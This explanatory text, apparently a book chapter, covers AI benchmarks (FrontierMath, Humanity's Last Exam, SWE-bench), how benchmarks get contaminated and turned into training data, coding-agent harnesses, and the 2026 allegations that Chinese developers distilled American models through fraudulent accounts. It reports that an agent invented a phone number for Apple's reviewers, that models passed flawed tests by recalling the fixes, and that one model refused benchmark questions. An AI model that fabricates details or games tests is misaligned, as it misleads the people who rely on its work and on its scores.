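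Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the problems, and OpenAI said it had not used them to guide the development of o3. Outsiders could not check these claims. Even without training on a problem, a developer can use it to choose between versions of a model, which might raise the score. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's result but told an online forum that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

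Later tests give some evidence about whether access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on problems that OpenAI had with results on problems that Epoch AI had held back. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of those held back, as one would expect if access had helped. On Tier 4, though, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those held back. GPT-5.2 Pro had similarly solved 18% and 50% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

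The Tier 4 results make it unlikely that OpenAI's models were simply repeating solutions they had seen. The two groups of problems were small (28 and 20) and may have differed in difficulty, so access could still have given the models a modest advantage.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the dataset. In June Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. The new version has 338 problems, including 43 in Tier 4.

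Secrecy is probably part of the reason FrontierMath's errors lasted so long. FutureHouse could audit HLE because its questions were public, but outsiders could not audit FrontierMath in the same way. Publishing the problems would have exposed the errors sooner, but the problems and their solutions might then have ended up in training data.

The correction also makes Tier 4 scores hard to compare over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5 Pro's result, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the latest one.

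| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | Original |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected |

Two of the 43 corrected problems are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41. A model that solves 40 of those scores 97.6%, and OpenAI's figure appears to be that score rounded up.

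Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems. If all 19 errors would have caused correct solutions to be marked wrong, the highest possible score on the old set was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was closer to the maximum than it looked. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. The errors therefore mattered more for judging how much models could still improve than for comparing them.

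FrontierMath's Tier 4 separated the strongest models for only a little over a year, even on a generous reading of the older scores.

### Progress on Humanity's Last Exam

HLE has lasted longer, although scores rose quickly at first. In February 2025, weeks after the exam came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research agent had scored 26.6%. The agent searches for information and works on a question for 5 to 30 minutes. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

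In mid-2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured a score of 53% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions because of its safeguards, and that the score included answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8 where Fable 5 had refused.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the highest recent score, 74.2% for that model with tools. This is far above o3-mini's 13.4%, but o3-mini had no tools and took only the text questions. Some of the improvement therefore comes from being able to look things up or run code. Zoom set up its own ranking, *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, partly because other lists mixed results from the full exam and the text-only version.

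### Who can take the exams, and at what price

Anyone can download HLE's public questions, so developers of open-weight models can run the exam themselves. R1 was among the models in the organisers' early results. By December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had reached 30.6%, the latest open-weight result in Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer known for its open-weight Kimi models, reported 54.0% for Kimi K2.6. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks Kimi K2.6 above Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 46.9%.

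Both figures come from the developers, who may have used different tools and settings, so the ranking doesn't show that Kimi was the better model. On HLE-Diamond, a more carefully checked version of the exam, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2%. An open-weight developer can report a respectable score on a well-known exam and still be far behind on a more carefully checked version.

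FrontierMath is less accessible than Humanity's Last Exam. Developers can practise on its 12 public problems, but they need Epoch AI to test their models on the rest. OpenAI is the exception because it already has most of the problems.

Testing other companies' models can be expensive for a small group. Tokenfeed, a news site, puts the cost of one HLE run with Claude Fable 5 at about $2,200, more than three times what Stanford's group spent on Alpaca. That is roughly 90 cents a question if the run covered all 2,500. At Tokenfeed's price, comparing five such models with three runs each would cost $33,000. Many models would cost less than Fable 5, but a small group may still have to use a sample of the questions or rely on published scores.

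Testing one's own model is cheaper. A university group with an open-weight model pays for its own machines and for a grader. The grader compares two short answers, which takes much less computation than solving the problem. Writing a new exam in HLE's style probably costs more than testing a model on one. If contributors sent each of the 70,000 attempts to at least four models, screening alone required at least 280,000 model answers.

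### Puzzles that people can solve

The ARC-AGI tests are difficult in a different way. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first in 2019, and the non-profit ARC Prize now runs the series. In the early versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the rules.

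People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, whereas the best model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. A model may fail an HLE question only because it lacks a fact known to a few specialists, but people can learn what an ARC-AGI-3 game requires by playing it. Checking that a game has a solution also doesn't require a rare expert.

This did not make the test last longer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026, and according to a statement on OpenAI's launch page, the model played more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

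## SWE-bench, from test to training ground

Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath relied on experts to write hard questions. A group based mainly at Princeton had earlier found a cheaper source of problems in the public records of open-source software. Their benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), tests whether a model can fix real faults in large programs, and a computer checks each fix. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Less than three years later, the leading models scored about 80% on a cleaned-up version, and OpenAI, which had paid for the cleaning, told other developers to stop using it.

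### What a task looks like

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where each project has its own repository. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A developer with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. A careful developer also adds tests, short programs that check whether the code does what it should.

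The Princeton group collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks without anyone having to write questions or an answer key.

The model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the code as it stood before the fix, about 438,000 lines on average. It must produce a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The grading program applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and should now pass. The others passed all along and are run to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

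One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had complained that Sphinx formatted a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained found the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. In simplified form:

| Setting | Original code | Correct fix | Model's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
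| On | Old format | New format | New format |
| Off | Old format | Old format | New format |

One of the tests checked the output with the setting off, so the model failed the task.

In these first experiments, the models had no tools. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote its patch in a single answer. When the search could return up to 27,000 tokens of code, it missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Giving the models more code didn't help, because they struggled to find the lines that mattered. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks with up to 13,000 tokens of code and 1.22% with up to 50,000. Even when the researchers supplied exactly the files that the original developer had edited, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%.

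### What a harness adds

A programmer would normally look around the code, try a change, run it and try again. A harness lets a model do the same. It is a program around the model that passes on instructions, carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Some of the same researchers built one for SWE-bench, which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) describe in *SWE-agent*. At each step the model writes a short thought and one command. An agent working on the Sphinx problem might issue commands like these:

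```
search_dir "Other Parameters"
open sphinx/ext/napoleon/docstring.py
goto 684
edit 684:686
```

The search commands return at most 50 matches, and if there are more, SWE-agent prompts the model for a narrower query. The file viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time. The edit command replaces a range of lines, but SWE-agent rejects the edit if the new code contains certain errors. The prompt explains the commands and can include a demonstration of a solved task, much like a one-shot prompt with actions in place of answers. To save space, SWE-agent shortens all but the last five results to a single line each.

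SWE-agent left the weights of the underlying model, GPT-4 Turbo, unchanged. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of using it on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 easier tasks:

| Method | Solved (%) | Average cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Search program picks files, model answers once | 2.7 | $0.13 |
| Model uses an ordinary command line | 11.0 | $1.46 |
| Model uses SWE-agent | 18.0 | $1.67 |

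Just over half of the improvement came from letting the model act, and the rest from giving it commands designed for it. On the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the tasks when it gave a single answer and 12.5% when it used SWE-agent.

The design of the tools affected how well the model did. Without the edit command, its score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. With a search tool that showed matches one at a time, as a text editor does for people, it scored 12.0%, below the 15.7% it scored with no special search tool. The model tended to step through every match until it reached its spending limit or filled its context window.

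Anyone could download SWE-agent, but it worked well only with a strong model. Yang and colleagues tried several open models, including Llama 3, and found that they performed poorly. Llama 3 could process only 8,000 tokens at a time, too few for a long session with a large program. As with chain-of-thought prompting, the researchers needed access to a strong model but did not have to own one.

Other groups soon built their own harnesses. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes several, including OpenHands, a general platform for coding agents, and Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. The harness could matter more than the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4's published scores on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based method to 28.3% with a harness called CodeR.

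Elaborate harnesses later became less necessary. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model only an ordinary command line, much like the setup that had scored 11% with GPT-4 Turbo. It scored 65% on the human-checked set, according to the news list on the SWE-bench website, and mini-SWE-agent's *The minimal AI software engineering agent* later reported 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The team's default ranking now runs every model in this harness, which makes it easier to compare the models themselves.

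Models had apparently learned to do much of what SWE-agent's commands had done for them, just as they had learned to reason in steps without being prompted to. A specialised harness can still help, because the leading developers now train their models to use the tools in their own harnesses.

### Three human reviewers for every task

Because the tasks were built automatically, their tests came from developers who had already seen the fix, and some checked for details that the issue never mentioned. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user pointed out that a function ignored one of its options. To pass, a model had to make the function issue a warning in the exact words that the project's developers later agreed on, in a discussion the model couldn't see.

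In August 2024 OpenAI worked with the Princeton group to remove such tasks. OpenAI used SWE-bench in its safety framework to assess how well its models could work on their own, and was concerned that faulty tasks made the models look weaker than they were. It hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and dropped any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem.

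The reviewers flagged 38% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61% for tests that might reject a correct solution. In all, OpenAI removed 68% of the tasks, though it acknowledged that its rule was probably too strict. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, using Agentless, solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark.

Some of that difference came from an easier mix of tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the old set had contained many nearly impossible tasks. University researchers had built a useful test cheaply, and a frontier developer could afford the expert labour to repair it. OpenAI released the 500 tasks and all of its reviewers' notes, so both groups used the repaired test.

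### Turning the test into training data

A task that a computer can grade is also useful for training, because a developer can train a model only on the attempts that pass, as STaR did with worked solutions. Jimenez and colleagues took a first step in 2023 by releasing 19,000 issues and fixes from 37 other repositories. The open-weight model they fine-tuned on this data solved only 0.7% of SWE-bench with the search program. The data contained finished fixes but not the steps that led to them, and it didn't include working copies of the programs for running tests.

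Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, used SWE-bench's own scripts to extract training tasks from other repositories and check them. Getting old versions of each program to run took about 200 hours of human work, and they ended up with 2,438 usable tasks. They then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt tasks in the OpenHands harness and recorded every command and result. They kept 491 successful attempts, each about 19 steps long, and used them to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder series. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

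This is distillation again, except that the student copies a sequence of actions. The examples also helped most versions of the student avoid getting stuck repeating the same command, a common failure in open models. The researchers then trained a second model, called a verifier, to judge which of several attempts was most likely to be right, and using it raised the score to 32.0%. When the student instead trained on its own successful attempts, it did not improve.

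SWE-smith made the tasks much cheaper by reversing the order of work. SWE-bench and SWE-Gym started with an old bug and then had to reconstruct the program around it. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, started with a program that already worked and added bugs to it. They did this in four ways:

- A language model rewrote a function, with or without instructions to introduce a mistake.
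- A program changed the code mechanically, for example by deleting a loop or swapping an operator.
- A language model undid an earlier pull request.
- A program combined several of these bugs into one harder task.

SWE-smith kept a bug only if it made at least one existing test fail, and had a language model write an issue describing it. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

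The teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 58.2% of Verified with SWE-agent. The group collected 5,016 successful attempts, at most three per task, because repeating easy tasks too often made the student worse. The table compares the student's scores on Verified before and after training in the two projects.

| | SWE-Gym | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,438 | 50,137 |
| Teacher | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
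| Successful attempts used | 491 | 5,016 |
| Student | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters |
| Before (%) | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| After (%) | 20.6 | 40.2 |

The $1,360 doesn't include the cost of running the teacher model. The group made 17,906 attempts with a limit of $2 each, so the attempts could have cost up to about $36,000. That is far more than Alpaca's $600 but within reach of a well-funded university group.

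The second student's better result came partly from a stronger teacher and ten times as many examples, so it doesn't show that artificial bugs make better training material. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compared the two collections under the same conditions, and SWE-smith's did slightly worse despite its size. The paper's own project, Scale-SWE, therefore built a large collection from real pull requests. Training on that data raised a newer 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%.

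These student models trained on repositories outside SWE-bench, so this training did not include the test problems. But it used the same kind of issue and the same grading rule, so their scores on Verified probably overstate how much they improved at programming in general.

### A grader that hands out rewards

With reinforcement learning, a model can learn from a project's tests without a teacher, much as R1 learned from checked answers in mathematics. *SWE-RM* (2025) names three open-weight models whose developers used rewards based on running code: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1. Faulty tests are a problem for this method, as they are for a benchmark. If a test rejects a correct fix, training discourages the model from writing that fix. A single reward at the end of a long attempt also gives little information about which steps were useful.

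Some software is now designed for both testing and training. In May 2025 a group led by researchers at Stanford and the Laude Institute released Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks in a computer's command line. In November 2025 they followed it with a harder version and a new platform, Harbor. Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that agent developers wanted to improve their agents as well as evaluate them. Harbor can run thousands of attempts at once in containers (isolated software environments) and has interfaces for collecting the attempts for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

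A small developer can therefore get a ready-made environment for training an agent, without the months of engineering that the first such systems needed. But these environments also make benchmark scores harder to interpret. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on. Keeping the test questions secret only partly solves this problem, because the training tasks may closely resemble them. A model can then score well on new questions of a familiar type and still do poorly on real work.

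### Two audits by OpenAI

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

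About 82 of the 500 tasks were therefore flawed, even if the 362 that OpenAI did not audit were all sound. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the record. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned about the option from a later version of the software.

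To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answers itself. All three models could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from one of the fixes word for word.

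This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points they gained. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues found that most models scored about the same on older and newer issues, and hoped that models would be unlikely to cheat in this way. By 2026 the fixes had been public for years, and frontier models had trained on much more code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI. It had questioned models about Pro's tasks too, and found fewer and milder cases of prior exposure.

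OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The top score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then examined separately. The agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. The engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

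If all the broken tasks had rejected correct solutions, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models that scored 80% must have passed some of them. One likely reason is that some tests were too lenient. The engineers thought the main problem with 9.4% of all tasks was that their tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

OpenAI traces the flaws to the source of the tasks. Developers write issues and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, and they often settle the details in a long discussion. Collecting the tasks with an automated script made SWE-bench easy to build, but a script can't supply the missing context, so the benchmark is hard to keep reliable.

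### After SWE-bench

No single benchmark took over. OpenAI did not name a replacement for SWE-bench Pro and called for new tests that experienced developers write specifically for models, which will cost much more than collecting pull requests. The original SWE-bench team has moved on to broader tasks. Its CodeClash (November 2025) gives models a goal instead of a specific bug to fix, and ProgramBench (May 2026) has them write whole programs from scratch. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is another alternative, though its developers also built it as a source of training environments.

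Kapoor and colleagues propose studying a few long, realistic projects closely, alongside benchmarks. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention from a person, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The researchers read its logs and found that it had made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown. The trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A single project can show that something is possible, but it can't rank models or show how reliably they succeed.

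Verified is still in use, especially among researchers who train smaller models and want to compare them with earlier ones. Epoch AI still lists results in *SWE-bench Verified* but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Instructions and tools for coding agents

Early users of GPT-3 shared prompts that made it reason better. Users of coding agents now share files and connections that give an agent information about a project or access to other software. Three conventions have spread widely:

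| Convention | What it provides | First released by | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | A standard way to connect a model to tools and data | Anthropic, November 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft |
| AGENTS.md | A text file of instructions for agents working in a repository | OpenAI and other makers of coding agents, August 2025 | Cursor, Google's Jules and many open-source projects |
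| Agent Skills | Folders of instructions and scripts that an agent opens when a task calls for them | Anthropic, October 2025 | OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot |

MCP saves work because a company can write one connector for its database and use it with agents from several developers. Agent Skills save space in the model's input because the agent first sees only a short description of each skill and reads the full instructions if it needs them. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI handed MCP and AGENTS.md to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, so a single laboratory no longer controls either one.

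An AGENTS.md file might contain lines like these:

```
Run the unit tests with: pytest tests/unit
Avoid running the full test suite. It takes over 20 minutes.
Use the existing error classes in errors.py.
```

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a similar file called CLAUDE.md. By early 2026, over 60,000 public repositories had such files, and agent developers recommended them. Two studies that year used SWE-bench-style tasks to test whether the files help.

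*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which could easily be chance. The generated files lowered it by about 2 points, which could also be chance, and increased costs by 23%. The agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more, but this didn't produce more correct solutions. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to skip generated files for now and to write only what an agent couldn't learn from the project's other documentation.

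The second study, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), used newer models. Khatri ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17, three times under each condition. Claude Code solved 53.3% without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. The study is too small to rule out a modest effect, and Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

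Khatri also found that when agents narrowly failed, they had usually made a programming mistake or chosen the wrong design, which no fact about the repository would have prevented. In one project, though, the file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about 23% sooner, although this comparison covers only five tasks.

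## The 2026 dispute over copied outputs

The university projects SWE-Gym and SWE-smith trained small models on solutions written by GPT-4o and Claude, and openly described how they did it. In 2026 American developers accused Chinese competitors of doing much the same in secret, for commercial models and on a far larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, but those restrictions are contractual, and, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune, American export controls did not cover the practice.

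### From a memo to a joint advisory

On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, and that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately a year earlier, soon after DeepSeek released R1. Google published a complaint the same day as the memo. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

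Anthropic followed on 23 February with a more detailed report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for use in reinforcement learning |
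| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, which OpenAI's memo singled out, accounts for about 1%. Anthropic also claims that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

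Anthropic soon reported larger figures. In a 10 June letter to two senators, reported by Euronext, it attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba. In September, according to ThePrint, it attributed over 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and kept the replies as training data.

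By then the US government had taken up the accusation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo about it in April. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of taking billions of tokens from American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies went further than most of the other accusers by describing distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

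### Models that came out too late

In the advisory, the agencies allege that DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. However, it later released updated versions under similar names, and the agencies don't specify which versions they mean. The table shows the listed models alongside those updates.

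| American model | Released | Next V3 or R1 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
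| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Of the models listed, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o could certainly have contributed to the original R1. (OpenAI has released nothing under two of the listed names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", so the agencies presumably mean versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.) Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews could have contributed to the updates of spring 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to V3.2, released in December, well outside the period the agencies give. The simplest explanation is that the advisory treats several DeepSeek models as one, but plain mistakes are also possible.

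The advisory is therefore weak evidence about how DeepSeek built R1, which it released in January 2025. The list also omits o1, the reasoning model that R1 matched and the most obvious one to copy.

The agencies claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Moonshot had released K3 by 23 July. The six weeks between the releases are too short to build a new base model on such data, but they may be enough for the last stages of training.

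The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used. OpenAI released that model's weights for anyone to download, so using its outputs is hardly comparable to opening fraudulent accounts.

### Evidence from outside the accusers

Most of the numbers come from companies that compete with the accused. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by SCSP, an American think tank that shares the accusers' concern, describes the counts as provider-reported allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic cites network addresses, account data and reports from other companies as grounds for its attributions. It can tell, at least roughly, who sent a request, but not what happened to the answers. Some of the traffic may not have been for training. According to the advisory, MiniMax's staff also used Claude Code for their ordinary programming.

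Anthropic also has an interest in the policy. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that Anthropic also argued for export controls on chips in its February announcement. This is a reason to want a second source for the counts, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Chinese researchers have supplied some of that evidence themselves. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. These papers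 show that the practice was common and, at least in research, not very secret, but they don't confirm the huge counts or the fraudulent accounts.

Toner (2026) takes a similar position in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner heads a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. She thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that public information doesn't show how much they gain from it. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

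### How much the answers could teach

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a developer learned. If an exchange means one request and one reply, an agent that works through a programming task in 19 steps, about the average in SWE-Gym, produces 19 exchanges. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would then amount to about 680,000 attempts at such tasks. The *s1* group got most of its improvement from only 1,000 well-chosen solutions, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are not necessarily negligible, even though the other counts are larger.

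The advisory's "billions of tokens" would be a tiny addition to the 14.8 trillion tokens originally used to train R1's base model. But DeepSeek used about 4.3 billion tokens of R1's solutions to train its six student models to reason. A few billion tokens can therefore make a large difference to how a pretrained model reasons while adding almost nothing to its knowledge.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes much the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects measures against distillation to slow the updates Chinese laboratories release between their major models, because those updates depend on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The major models depend more on computing power for the original training run.

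If Nathan Lambert is right that models also need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, copied answers alone won't produce a good agent. But a stronger model can make that training cheaper. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that some of the traffic was meant to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks. A developer that does this still pays for the training but doesn't have to build the graders and tasks itself.

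According to Reuters, a US official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation, since benchmark scores can't separate a developer's own progress from copied skills. In its chart of Epoch AI's capability index, China's best model trailed America's by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns that Anthropic has counted. Developers could have copied outputs earlier without anyone counting, but the copying in the later, much larger counts can't explain narrowing that had already happened.

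Copied skills can also look broader than they are. According to ASIS International, Kratsios warned in his memo that copying could give foreign developers much cheaper models that seem to match the originals "on select benchmarks". This is close to what Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023. It fits poorly with the claim that distillation has let Chinese developers catch up, because if the copies only appear comparable, the American lead is safer than the accusers suggest.

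### The replies

Moonshot has denied the allegations several times and attributes Kimi K3's improvement to architectural changes. Alibaba did not immediately respond to reports of Anthropic's June letter. In its R1 paper, still its fullest public account, DeepSeek denies deliberately using generated text to train the base model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that when American officials first accused Moonshot over K3 in July, several researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence.

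China's government has rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese developers. Its officials were more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to bring cheap models into factories, but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

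Critics also accuse the American companies of a double standard. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases. The magazine asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own and had received no answer by the time it published the article.

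At least one American company has reportedly trained on a Chinese model's outputs too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Moonshot had released K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need to evade any controls to use it. If Moonshot did train on Claude's outputs, Inkling may have acquired some of Claude's traits through K2.5.

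### Closing the routes

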